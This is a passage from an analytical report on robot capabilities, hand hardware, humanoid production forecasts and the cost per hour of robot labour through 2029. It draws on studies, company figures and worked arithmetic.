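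In *SEAR* (2026), agents go further and train a VLA. They collect examples, select the useful ones, train the model, test it and choose the next experiment. If such agents become good enough, they could invent the better training methods that Michael describes. In the work published so far, they mostly apply and combine known methods.

Practice doesn't guarantee improvement. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covered about 28,000 simulated attempts by coding agents. Success depended on whether the agents could identify why an attempt had failed, reason about shapes and positions, and change the right parts of the code. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent revised its own library of robot skills over five rounds. The robot missed fewer grasps, but its overall score was 37.0, compared with 38.0 without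 the library. Each task got only one practice run, so a longer process might work better.

### What cheap thinking can't speed up

AI can make programming, analysing failures and designing experiments much faster. Physical trials still take as long as the robot needs to move and reset, and someone has to repair whatever breaks.

Suppose thinking and programming take 60% of a research project and robot trials take the other 40%. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 2.2 times faster (1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.06)). Even instant thinking would make it only 2.5 times faster. If AI made thinking and programming ten times faster and a good simulator replaced half of the real trials, the project would be about 3.8 times faster. The percentages are illustrative, but the example shows why simulators matter so much to Michael's argument.

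Reliability is especially slow to check. Showing with reasonable confidence that a robot is at least 99.9% reliable takes about 3,000 successes in a row. XDOF can run 480 trials a day on its six workstations, so checking one short task would take just over six days, and 100 such tasks about 20 months. Spending more on equipment can shorten this kind of delay. A company with 60 workstations could check all 100 tasks in two months.

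Some delays are harder to shorten by buying more equipment. If a gripper wears out after six months of use, running 60 grippers for three days each won't reveal it. Engineers can speed up some wear tests by working the parts harder, but they still need robots in real workplaces to find failures that didn't show up in the tests.

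## Checking whether robot bodies are good enough

Better AI can't strengthen a robot's fingers or enlarge its battery. If a skilled person can do a job by steering a robot remotely (teleoperation), the robot's body is good enough for that job. If the person fails, the body may still be good enough, because delays, poor views and the lack of touch make steering difficult.

### Jobs that people can do through a robot

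*Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compares bare hands with steered robot arms on ten everyday tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice. People did each task 40 times with each method. The robot had two-finger grippers for four tasks and five-fingered hands for the other six. The last column compares the total time for one round of all ten tasks.

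| Method | Success | Time compared with bare hands |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 99% | 1 |
| Steering arm that warns of failure | 98.5% | 6.2 times |
| Steering arm with force feedback | 90% | 7.2 times |
| Steering arm without feedback | 82% | 8.0 times |
| Virtual reality | 77% | 10.7 times |

People steering the robot in virtual reality failed 23% of the time. The robot's body can't explain those failures, because every steering method used the same robot. With the best method, operators felt growing resistance when software predicted that their movement would fail. They succeeded almost as often as with their bare hands, but were so slow that 24 hours of steering would produce less than four hours of human work.

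Some of this slowness is a choice. In *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026), 16 people moved an eye-surgery instrument by hand and through a robot. Using the robot took about three times as long, although the instrument travelled a shorter distance. The robot was limited to 1.5 degrees a second, while hand movements reached 14.4. Slow movement makes sense near someone's retina, but a robot stacking towels could go faster.

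These tests involve light work in a prepared place. For heavier work, people already operate cranes, excavators and underwater vehicles through controls, so an AI with an operator's skill wouldn't need a new body for those jobs. Factories can also avoid much of the need for hands by fixing a screwdriver or welding torch directly to a robot arm.

Installation and repair are harder. An electrician may have to push a stiff cable through a wall, reach a connector behind a cabinet or pull hard while standing on a ladder. Even an expert operator controlling one of today's robots would probably fail at many of these jobs. But people with two-hook artificial hands farm and weld, so intelligence can make up for a lot of crudeness in the hardware. These people still have the rest of a human body, though, and can feel some of the force on the hook through the cable that works it.

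### Joints, strength and lifetime of hands

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) defines a dexterous hand as one that can change an object's position or angle without putting it down. A gripper with two parallel fingers can hold almost anything but can barely turn it. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) compares more than 40 hands, including those below. Most of the figures come from the hands' makers or the press.

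| Hand | Independently driven joints | Weight | Strength | Touch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspire RH56 | 6 | 0.5–0.6 kg | No figure | Optional, fingertips |
| Wuji Hand | 20 | Under 0.6 kg | About 15 N per fingertip | No figure |
| Linkerbot O30 | 20 | 0.74 kg | 30 kg load | No figure |
| BrainCo Revo 3 | 21 | No figure | 70 N grip | Palm and fingertips |
| Unitree Dex5-S | 22 | 0.62 kg | No figure | Pro version only |
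| Shadow Dexterous Hand | 20 | About 4.3 kg with forearm | No figure | Various options |

Most of the best hands now have 20 to 22 driven joints, and adding more may not help much. The electronics company Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 joints held objects stably 15–38% more often than hands with 6 to 15. The gains shrank beyond 23 joints. Xiaomi makes a 21-joint hand, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

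Strength is a bigger problem. A force of 15 newtons (N) is roughly the weight of 1.5 kg. One low-cost hand can form all 33 grasps in a standard list, but its fingertips press with an average force of only about 2 N, the weight of an apple. Simple grippers are often stronger. The two-finger gripper in the teleoperation test can squeeze with up to 140 N, twice the grip force of the Revo 3.

A heavier hand also reduces how much the arm can lift. The arms in that test can carry 3.5 kg, so a Dex5-S would leave 2.9 kg for the object. A Shadow hand with its forearm would be too heavy for these arms to lift.

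Pei considers durability the main constraint on robot hands. Leading hands are rated for 300,000 to 500,000 grips, and a warehouse robot makes 8,000 to 10,000 a day. At that pace, a hand would last one to two months. It could last longer or shorter than that, because manufacturers' tests and warehouse work involve different loads. Companies that install robots reported that some popular hands failed after about 50 grasps of a 5 kg object.

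*Aero Hand Open* (2026) describes a test of a cheap, 3D-printed hand whose cables survived more than 400,000 cycles of opening and closing. The test lasted only about 90 hours, and the hand closed fully, so it wasn't holding anything.

A robot hand can do a job well and still wear out too quickly to be economical. If a Wuji Hand costs about $16,000 and lasts 300,000 grips, each grip costs about five cents, or more than $500 a day in a busy warehouse. This is a good reason to use suction cups and two-finger grippers wherever they work.

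### Rodney Brooks on touch

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that humanoids can't learn to use their hands well from video alone. The argument runs as follows:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people had already found ways to record what matters in each. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs.
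2. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and replay touch.
3. Human dexterity depends on touch. The hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip.
4. Video of people's hands therefore omits information that a robot needs, however many hours of it a company collects.

Brooks's best evidence is a pair of videos from a Swedish laboratory. A woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbs her fingertips, she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long.

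The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Brooks draws. The woman still lit the match, so losing fingertip touch slowed her but didn't stop her. However, she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand, and many robots can't sense comparable forces.

Robots with simple grippers have since weakened the argument further. Brooks cited Benjie Holson's everyday challenges as examples of the dexterity that humanoids lack, but Physical Intelligence's robots soon completed many of them with cameras and two-finger grippers. This shows that some precise work needs neither human-like hands nor a sense of touch. It doesn't refute Brooks's claim about humanoids, because those robots weren't humanoids with human-like hands.

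A commenter on the essay objected that a woman born without touch lives independently and holds a job. Brooks replied that she works as a law clerk, and that factory work and nursing require much more dexterity. People in those jobs also reach into places they can't see and pick out the right object by feel, and a camera can't replace touch there.

Several results collected by Pei support Brooks's view on the value of better data. A robot model called Liber-0 learned more from 10,000 hours of recordings from sensor gloves than from 2 million hours of web video. In another project, adding touch sensors to the fingertips raised success rates by an average of 25%.

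Brooks also has a commercial interest, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. His forecast that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away is much less certain than his point about missing data.

### The best touch sensors in 2026

Several companies now sell or are developing robot hands with touch sensors. Xiaomi's hand has 1,500 sensing points, and one from the Chinese company PaXini has 1,140. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian robot maker, reports that its sensors detect a force of 0.005 N, about the weight of half a gram. Some makers put a tiny camera behind a soft fingertip to film how the surface deforms. This gives the finest detail and can show when an object starts to slip.

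A robot may need far fewer than 17,000 sensors. Pei describes researchers who cut the number of sensors on a Shadow hand from 92 to 21 and kept 93% of its performance. Abuelsamen describes a hand that rotates objects without a camera, using 16 sensors that detect only whether they are touching something. Both results come from a limited set of tasks, so they don't show that 16 or 21 sensors would be enough for a plumber's work.

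Gentle contact isn't always better. In *DexTeleop-0* (2026), a controller that reduced the force on a robot's thumb also made novice operators less successful at inserting a peg. A robot has to match its force to each job. Data from one type of sensor is also hard to reuse on another.

### Tesla's Optimus

Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, has the best-documented hand problems. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has repeatedly set dates that the company then missed.

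| Date | Musk's target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Robots working in Tesla factories by the end of 2024 | Musk moved this to 2025 |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026, "hopefully" | No outside deliveries by October 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots in 2025, or at least several thousand | Tesla also dropped a lower target of 5,000 |
| October 2026 | Outside deliveries around the end of 2027 | Still open |

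The 2024 targets come from *Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later* (Morris, 2024), and the January 2025 target comes from Tom's Hardware. Heise's *Optimus Bot* attributes the cancellation of the 5,000 target to problems with the hands. Quartz reported that Tesla was stockpiling nearly complete bodies that lacked hands and forearms.

Problems beyond the hands included overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and poor battery life, according to Digitimes. Tesla had moved the hand's motors into the forearm to make its movements more precise, but this added weight. Cables that run from the forearm to the fingers also stretch and rub, and engineers have to keep adjusting their tension.

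Tesla's production of Optimus robots has since grown from a few dozen in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, according to *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026). Tesla uses most of them for testing and data collection. It still has trouble assembling the hands reliably and making them last. It is developing a touch-sensing glove that workers can replace quickly, so a factory could throw away a worn glove and keep the hand.

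On Tesla's October earnings call, Musk agreed with an engineer that the hand was the main hardware problem. In *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Fred Lambert (2026) reports that Tesla also has to improve its custom gears and make sure the robot doesn't wear out after a month. XPeng and Boston Dynamics face similar problems, so Tesla's management can't be the whole explanation.

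In July 2024 Musk said Tesla would supply other companies in 2026, but not in which part of the year. If he meant the end of 2026, the target slipped by 12 months over the next 27 months, and if it keeps slipping at that rate, outside deliveries will start in late 2028. If he meant the middle of 2026, the target slipped by 18 months, and at that rate deliveries will start in spring 2030. An earlier date in 2026 would give a later start still. This projection is crude because it uses only two dates, but it is a better starting point than taking the latest target at face value.

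### Batteries, falls and breakdowns

Humanoids run for one to eight hours per charge, according to the investment blog michaeljbarone, and one completed an eight-hour shift at a Siemens plant in Germany. Running time varies widely because harder work uses more power. A 3 kWh battery lasts six hours at 500 watts, but only an hour and a half at 2,000 watts.

In a building with electricity, the need to recharge mostly adds cost. If a robot works for four hours and charges for one, the owner needs five robots to keep four working. Spare batteries would be cheaper than extra robots, and a robot at a fixed workstation can plug into the mains.

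Falling is a more serious problem. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. A robot twice as tall as another with the same proportions is about eight times as heavy and has twice as far to fall, so its fall releases about 16 times as much energy. A video of someone standing beside a small humanoid is therefore poor evidence that a large one is safe. Walking robots also have stiff legs driven by powerful motors, and these legs can hit someone hard as the robot tries to recover its balance.

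A commenter who appears to work for Agility Robotics, the maker of the humanoid Digit, replied that factories can keep people and robots apart. The commenter also said two years was a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting. The estimate doesn't cover hospitals, where a robot might have to support a patient's weight. A wheeled robot with a heavy base is much less likely to fall, but it can't climb stairs.

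How often a robot breaks down is the hardest thing about its body to judge from public figures. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports Agility's claim that its Digit fleet has worked more than 65,000 hours at customer sites. This is good evidence that customers keep using Digit, but it doesn't show how often the robots break down.

More joints make breakdowns more frequent. Suppose motors fail at random, after an average of 10,000 hours of use. A humanoid with 30 motors in its body and 20 in each hand would have a motor failure about every 143 hours, or once a week if it works 20 hours a day. A simpler wheeled robot with 18 motors would have one about every four weeks. The 10,000 hours is an assumption, and other parts fail too. Figure reported that the forearm was the most common point of failure when its humanoids worked at a BMW plant.

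### Blocked jobs and costlier jobs

Buyers can get around some of these shortfalls by spending more, for example on spare hands or batteries. Other shortfalls rule out particular jobs until the hardware improves.

| Shortfall | Work it blocks | Work it makes slower or costlier |
|---|---|---|
| Little sense of touch | Connecting a plug behind a panel | Packing objects in plain view |
| Weak fingers | Freeing a stuck valve by hand | Driving screws with a tool fixed to the arm |
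| Short-lived hands | Long jobs where nobody can make repairs | Picking thousands of items a day |
| Short running time | Full shifts far from electricity | Indoor work near a charger |
| Dangerous falls | Lifting patients with a walking robot | Factory work inside a fence |

Most of the blocked jobs are in repair, construction and care, where the robot has to adapt to the building or the person. Few are in warehouses or well-planned factories.

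### Why hardware improves more slowly

A developer can send a new model to every robot overnight. A new hand has to go through several steps first:

1. Engineers change the design, and suppliers make new parts and often new moulds. Shortages of reducers or small motors can delay this.
2. The company assembles enough hands to see whether workers or machines can build them consistently.
3. Testers run the hands until parts wear out.
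4. Safety engineers check the robot again, because a stronger or heavier hand can cause different injuries.

Pei says industrial hands will need to last for about a million grips. A million cycles take almost ten days at the speed of the *Aero Hand Open* test, but 100 days at 10,000 grips a day with real objects, heat and dirt. If a part fails near the end, engineers may have to replace it and restart the test.

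If the four steps took ten months in total, a company could complete three rounds between December 2026 and the end of 2029. It could go faster by testing several designs at once or starting one round before the previous one has finished. Makers can also design hands for easy repair. On one 13-joint hand from the Chinese company DH-Robotics, a technician can replace the touch sensors without taking a finger apart.

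## Estimating how many robots could exist by the end of 2029

No matter how capable robots become, they can do a large share of physical work by the end of 2029 only if factories build enough of them in the next three years.

Denain and Rivière (2026), the Epoch AI researchers who also surveyed robot abilities, give the most detailed estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They suppose that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks, so that demand is enormous and funding is not a constraint, and ask how fast production could grow with ordinary human managers and workers running the factories.

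### Production in 2025

The last column of the table assumes that demand jumps at the end of 2027.

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time | Possible yearly output at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million as a central estimate |
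| Arm | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate |
| Wheeled | 33 million | 3.5 years | 150–600 million, from wartime growth rates alone |
| Drone | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so adding up the second column would say very little about physical work.

The humanoid growth rate is the least reliable in the table, because doubling is easy when output starts at a few hundred and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. If output kept doubling every six months, factories would make about 75 million humanoids a year by 2031, which Denain and Rivière treat as speculative. In their scenario, the doubling time lengthens to about nine months, and output reaches 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because customers buy them for inspection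 and security, and Chinese makers have cut the entry price to about $1,600.

### Humanoid shipments in 2026

Shipments since then suggest that 200,000 a year is realistic. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026. It counted over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). That is about as many as makers shipped in all of 2025, and a rate of 64,000 a year. Output would have to double about every ten months to reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, and it has recently grown faster than that.

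Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots are being shipped. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide estimate of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000. Definitions may explain part of the gap, since only some counts include two-armed robots on wheels. An error of this size matters less than it seems, because output that doubles every nine months makes up a 30% shortfall in under five months.

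How customers use the robots matters more. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research or collecting training data. Another 19% went to service and guidance, such as work in shops. Manufacturing took 13% and warehousing 5%, together about 4,000 robots. In the third quarter, most of the growth came from shops, theme parks and other public places, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

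Kynge (2026), in *Is China’s humanoid robot industry a bubble?*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, describes fears that China's ambitions for robots exceed demand. Le Fil Robotique's *À quelle distance sont les humanoïdes chinois d'un véritable « moment ChatGPT » ?* (2026) summarizes the article and gives its figures as 33.6% for entertainment, 27% for data and research, and less than 20% for manufacturing and logistics. These are so close to Counterpoint's figures that they probably come from the same data, so they are not independent confirmation.

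Government policy supports some of the demand. Caixin Global (2026) reports that in June, Chinese ministries told local governments and state-owned companies to test humanoid robots, aiming for about 10,000 in commercial use by the end of 2026. But theme parks need a limited number of dancing robots, and a state-owned factory that buys ten to meet a target may not buy a hundred more. So for output to keep doubling until 2029, most buyers will have to be businesses that save money by using the robots. Factories that make entertainment robots today could, however, make useful ones later.

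### Growth after a jump in demand

To estimate how much a sudden need can speed up production, Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth before and after several wartime shocks. A multiplier of 2 means that output doubled every year. The last column divides the second multiplier by the first.

| Case | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
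| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The estimate uses a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, a range that covers planes, tanks and shells but not rubber or drones. Output that doubles every nine months grows about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by the speed-up gives 3.5 to 5.5, and three years at that rate would take humanoid output from 200,000 a year to somewhere between 10 and 30 million.

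Estimates based on these cases could be too high or too low. Governments at war can order car makers to build tanks, a power no robot company has. But robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any product in the table, so investors might pay to solve problems that wartime planners had to accept.

### Factories and reducers

The final estimate for humanoids is lower than 10 to 30 million because it takes time to build factories and produce parts. In China, a company in a hurry can build a factory in six to nine months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, but a company can refit an existing car plant in six to 10 months.

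Floor space shouldn't be a problem after that. Denain and Rivière estimate that a plant could make 0.09 humanoids a year per square foot. Making ten million a year would take about 110 million square feet, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. They based the estimate on a production target for Agility's factory, which they cut by 40% to allow for optimism. The factory makes 150 to 500 robots a year, less than a tenth of the reduced target. But car plants have a similar output per square foot, so the estimate is reasonable for a mature factory.

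Most parts are plentiful. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras made each year. The tightest limit is reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint that trade speed for force. The basic humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal reducers, for joints such as the elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which is enough of each type for 500,000 humanoids if none go to other uses.

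Better hands would lower this limit. Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motor units) in each hand, and hands that complex could triple the number of reducers per robot. If each robot needed three times as many reducers of every type, present supply would be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids a year. Robots with simple grippers would not need the extra reducers.

Makers can expand reducer production without the clean rooms that chip factories need. Based on existing plans, Denain and Rivière consider a doubling by 2028 and a fourfold increase by 2030 reasonable minimums. They think output could grow 10 to 30 times if demand jumped. Other parts would become scarce next. The world now makes enough torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's force and position, for about 1.25 million humanoids a year.

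### A worked estimate for the end of 2029

The study gives figures for the end of 2030, a year too late for this question. Working back to 2029 takes four steps:

1. Start with 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, when demand jumps.
2. Choose an output for the end of 2030. A cautious choice is 2.5 million a year, within the clearly achievable range. A fast one is 10 million, the top of the plausible range. These are 12.5 and 50 times the starting rate.
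3. Assume steady percentage growth. At the end of 2029, two of the three years have passed, so output is 200,000 × 12.5^(2/3), or about 1.1 million a year, in the cautious case. In the fast case it is 200,000 × 50^(2/3), or about 2.7 million.
4. Add up everything built in 2028 and 2029, which comes to about 1 million or 1.9 million robots. Roughly 200,000 older ones bring the stock to 1.2 or 2.1 million, if none has worn out.

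Steady growth is a generous assumption, because companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. In the second half of the table below, output therefore stays at 200,000 a year until the end of 2028 and grows only after that.

The last column converts robots into the equivalent number of human workers. Two million robots running 20 hours a day, seven days a week, work 280 million hours a week. At a third of human speed, that equals 93 million hours of human work, or about 2.3 million people working 40 hours a week.

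| Case | Yearly output, end of 2029 | Stock | Full-time workers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth, cautious | 1.1 million | 1.2 million | 1.4 million |
| Steady growth, fast | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 2.5 million |
| Delayed growth, cautious | 0.7 million | 0.8 million | 0.9 million |
| Delayed growth, fast | 1.4 million | 1.0 million | 1.2 million |

About 160 million people have jobs in the United States, and about 3.5 billion in the world. The work of 2.3 million people is about 1.4% of US employment, or 0.07% of the world's. Physical work makes up roughly 35% of the hours worked in the United States, so two million humanoids could do about 4% of that physical work if all of them worked there. Doing a quarter of it would take about 12 million humanoids.

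Not all of these robots will be in the United States. China made about 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. The US government has restricted imports of new foreign-made humanoids, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's site on world affairs, so American buyers would depend largely on domestic factories, which take longer to build.

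Speed matters as much as the number of robots. If two million humanoids worked as fast as people, they would do the work of 7 million people, or about an eighth of US physical work. But if buyers used them as they did in early 2026, only 18% would be in factories and warehouses. At a third of human speed, those robots would do the work of about 420,000 people.

The cautious case needs about twice the present supply of the scarcest reducers by the end of 2029, which existing expansion plans should roughly provide. The fast case needs more than five times as many. It also needs more than twice the present supply of torque sensors and encoders, though Denain and Rivière suspect they have underestimated how many of these the world makes.

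The date of the jump in demand is the weakest assumption. The end of 2027 is only about a year away, and the best robots still fail in 20–40% of attempts at unfamiliar tasks. If demand jumped at the end of 2028 instead, new Chinese factories would open in the second half of 2029 and new Western ones in 2030 or later, so the jump would add few robots by the end of 2029.

Demand might also grow without a jump. IDC (2026) forecasts shipments of over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. If shipments grew steadily to that number from the 50,000 that Counterpoint forecasts for 2026, about 600,000 humanoids would exist at the end of 2029. Omdia, another research firm, forecasts that yearly shipments of advanced robots could pass one million by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). Neither IDC nor Omdia seems to expect the kind of boom that Epoch AI describes, though market forecasters can be badly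 wrong about a new product.

### A billion robots from car factories

Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a much faster estimate, based on the weight of cars made each year. Factories make about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg in total. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg. If converted car factories could produce half as much weight in robots as they do in cars, they would make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. Car makers switched to planes and tanks within a few years during the Second World War, so Todd thinks the switch to robots might take less than five years once robots can replace human workers at a far lower cost.

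Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. An 80 kg humanoid has dozens of precisely driven joints, while most of a car's weight is in simpler parts. Building a billion humanoids of Epoch AI's basic design a year would take 6 billion planetary reducers, about 2,000 times present annual output. Converting a car plant provides a building, workers and some useful machines, but not the reducers. Electric-car suppliers could help with other parts, since McKinsey's *China’s humanoid robot edge* finds that many important humanoid components overlap with theirs. But it also finds that suppliers aren't ready to make some of the most valuable parts in high volumes.

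Todd acknowledges much of this uncertainty and asks readers who know manufacturing for corrections. In Todd's slower case, without car factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

Even if Todd's five-year estimate is right, most of the robots would arrive after 2029. If annual output grows by the same percentage each year, from 200,000 at the end of 2027 to a billion at the end of 2032, it would be about 6 million at the end of 2029. By then, 3.6 million robots would exist. If the five years began now, with output at 64,000 a year, about 11 million robots would exist at the end of 2029. They would be equivalent to nearly 13 million full-time workers, or about 8% of US employment. But companies won't convert the world's car plants to make robots until the robots can do the work.

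### Robots building robots

In all these estimates, people build and run the factories. If robots could do that work too, every new robot would help make more robots, and growth could speed up by itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates how quickly such a system could double if plentiful, highly capable AI directed today's machines.

One method compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturing added value equal to about half the worth of its physical capital. If all that value went into new factories and machines, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

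The other method estimates how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A robot that works day and night and matches the most productive people could do work worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price excludes the cost of building new factories, which would be very high at such speed. Forethought therefore lengthens the estimate to one to two years, then shortens it to about one because AI would also replace the engineers and managers. Its summary gives a more cautious real-world estimate of "a few years" for the first doublings.

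This is slower than the growth that Epoch AI considers achievable without help from robots. Humanoid output can double in less than a year because it starts from almost nothing and draws on the parts, machines and workers of a huge existing economy. Robots that build robots become important later, when production has used up the economy's spare capacity.

Labour isn't the main shortage in the early years. About 100,000 robots working at a third of human speed could replace the whole staff of plants that make 10 million humanoids a year. But companies could easily find 120,000 people for those jobs, so using robots instead would save wages without adding much output. Robots would help more if they sped up factory construction or the expansion of reducer production.

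AI could speed up robot manufacturing without doing physical work itself, by designing production lines, finding suppliers or directing human workers. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in history. Denain and Rivière leave this possibility out, so their ranges could be too low if such AI arrives by 2028. Installing equipment and testing parts for wear would still take time. Forethought expects rapid growth in robots to begin later than rapid growth in AI abilities, and to be slower. It also thinks that producing millions of humanoids would take years even after someone had developed a perfect one.

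### Arms, vehicles and redesigned workplaces

Counting humanoids may be the wrong approach, because most useful robots today are not humanoids. China alone had two million industrial robots in use and had installed nearly 300,000 in a year, according to The Star's *Does China have a robot bubble?* (2025). That existing stock is about as large as the fast estimate for the world's humanoids at the end of 2029. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* finds that mature factory robots have had the biggest economic effects in China so far. Wu (2026) makes the same point in the title of a Financial Times commentary, *China’s real robot revolution is not about humanoids*.

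Production figures support this objection. Even if arm production keeps growing as slowly as it did from 2022 to 2025, factories will make about 2.8 million arms from 2026 to the end of 2029. If all of them worked at human speed for 20 hours a day, they would match nearly 10 million full-time workers, four times as many as the humanoids in the fast case. An arm at a well-designed workstation can also be much faster than a humanoid.

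That number overstates new automation because many of the arms will replace worn-out ones or do scripted welding that robots already do. If a fifth of them took over work that people do now, they would do the work of about 2 million people, roughly the same as the humanoids. After a jump in demand, arm output could double every 10 to 16 months instead of every eight years and reach 2 to 3.7 million a year by the end of 2029. The totals for arms and humanoids can't simply be added because the two compete for many of the same reducers.

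Redesigning the workplace can let simple robots do more jobs. For example, a builder can have bathrooms assembled in a factory, where each pipe arrives in the same position and the work is predictable enough for robot arms, and then lift them into place with a crane. About 16% of US working time, equivalent to the work of roughly 26 million people, goes to handling objects in workspaces that engineers could make predictable. Arms could do far more than they do now without any humanoids, but each redesign takes planning and money, and it doesn't help with jobs like repairing a pipe in an old house.

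To run autonomously, vehicles and heavy machines, such as the wheel loader that Actor automated in Utah, often need only cameras, a computer and a way to work the controls. Companies could convert such machines much faster than they could build new robots, and shipment figures for humanoids would not include the converted machines.

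## Working out what a robot hour costs and how long adoption takes

Even if factories could build millions of capable robots, most employers would buy them only for jobs where a robot costs less than a worker. The figure to compare with a worker's hourly cost is the cost of a human-equivalent hour:

cost = (price ÷ working life in hours + maintenance + power + share of a supervisor's wage) × slowdown

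Everything in brackets is a cost per hour the robot runs. The slowdown is the number of hours the robot needs to do what a person does in one. It should count only finished work, so if a robot has to refold a fifth of its towels, the extra time raises its slowdown.

### A worked example

Suppose a $100,000 robot runs for 5,000 hours a year, or almost 14 hours a day, and lasts five years.

1. The price, spread over 25,000 hours, comes to $4.00 an hour.
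2. Maintenance at 10% of the price each year is $10,000, or $2.00 an hour.
3. Power costs $0.10 an hour.
4. A supervisor who earns $30 an hour looks after ten robots, which adds $3.00.
5. The total is $9.10 an hour. At a third of human speed, a human-equivalent hour costs three times as much, about $27.

The table shows what happens when one or two of these assumptions change.

| Change | Robot hour | Human-equivalent hour |
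|---|---|---|
| None | $9.10 | $27.30 |
| Price falls to $20,000 | $4.30 | $12.90 |
| Robot matches human speed | $9.10 | $9.10 |
| Both of these | $4.30 | $4.30 |
| One supervisor for every two robots | $21.10 | $63.30 |
| Robot runs only 2,000 hours a year | $18.10 | $54.30 |

Matching human speed saves more than cutting the price by 80%, because a faster robot also needs less supervision for the same work. At a third of human speed, even a robot that cost nothing to buy or maintain would cost $9.30 per human-equivalent hour.

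If a worker costs an employer $25 an hour, including taxes and benefits, the original robot costs slightly more than the worker and the $20,000 one about half as much. Where a worker costs $3 an hour, a local supervisor is cheaper too, but the robot itself isn't, so even with a $3-an-hour supervisor the $20,000 robot would cost $4.80 per human-equivalent hour. Robots could therefore spread through rich countries years before they made economic sense in poor ones.

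Some humanoids already cost $20,000 or less. The technology journalist John Koetsier (2026) described one at $3,555 as "slow, basic, cheap". But a low price only helps if the robot can do useful work for thousands of hours. The example's maintenance budget is also too small for a robot with delicate hands. At about five cents of wear per grip, a hand in a busy warehouse would add more than $20 to the robot's hourly cost. The example better fits a robot with suction cups or simple grippers.

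### Todd's estimate of under $1 an hour

Todd estimates that a humanoid will eventually cost less than $1 an hour to run, and possibly less than $0.20. The $1 estimate depends on these assumptions:

- The robot costs $10,000, a tenth of Todd's figure for today.
- It works day and night for three years, which puts the hardware at about $0.40 an hour.
- Maintenance costs a third of the price each year, or roughly another $0.40 an hour.
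- Power costs $0.03 an hour.
- The computing for the robot's AI, which might start at $10 an hour, becomes about three times cheaper every year until it hardly matters.
- The robot works at human speed without a supervisor.

The gap comes from price, speed and supervision rather than working life, since Todd's robot runs for about 26,000 hours in total, almost the same as the one in the example. If Todd's $10,000 robot worked at a third of human speed and shared a supervisor with nine others, a human-equivalent hour would cost about $11, of which $9 would be supervision.

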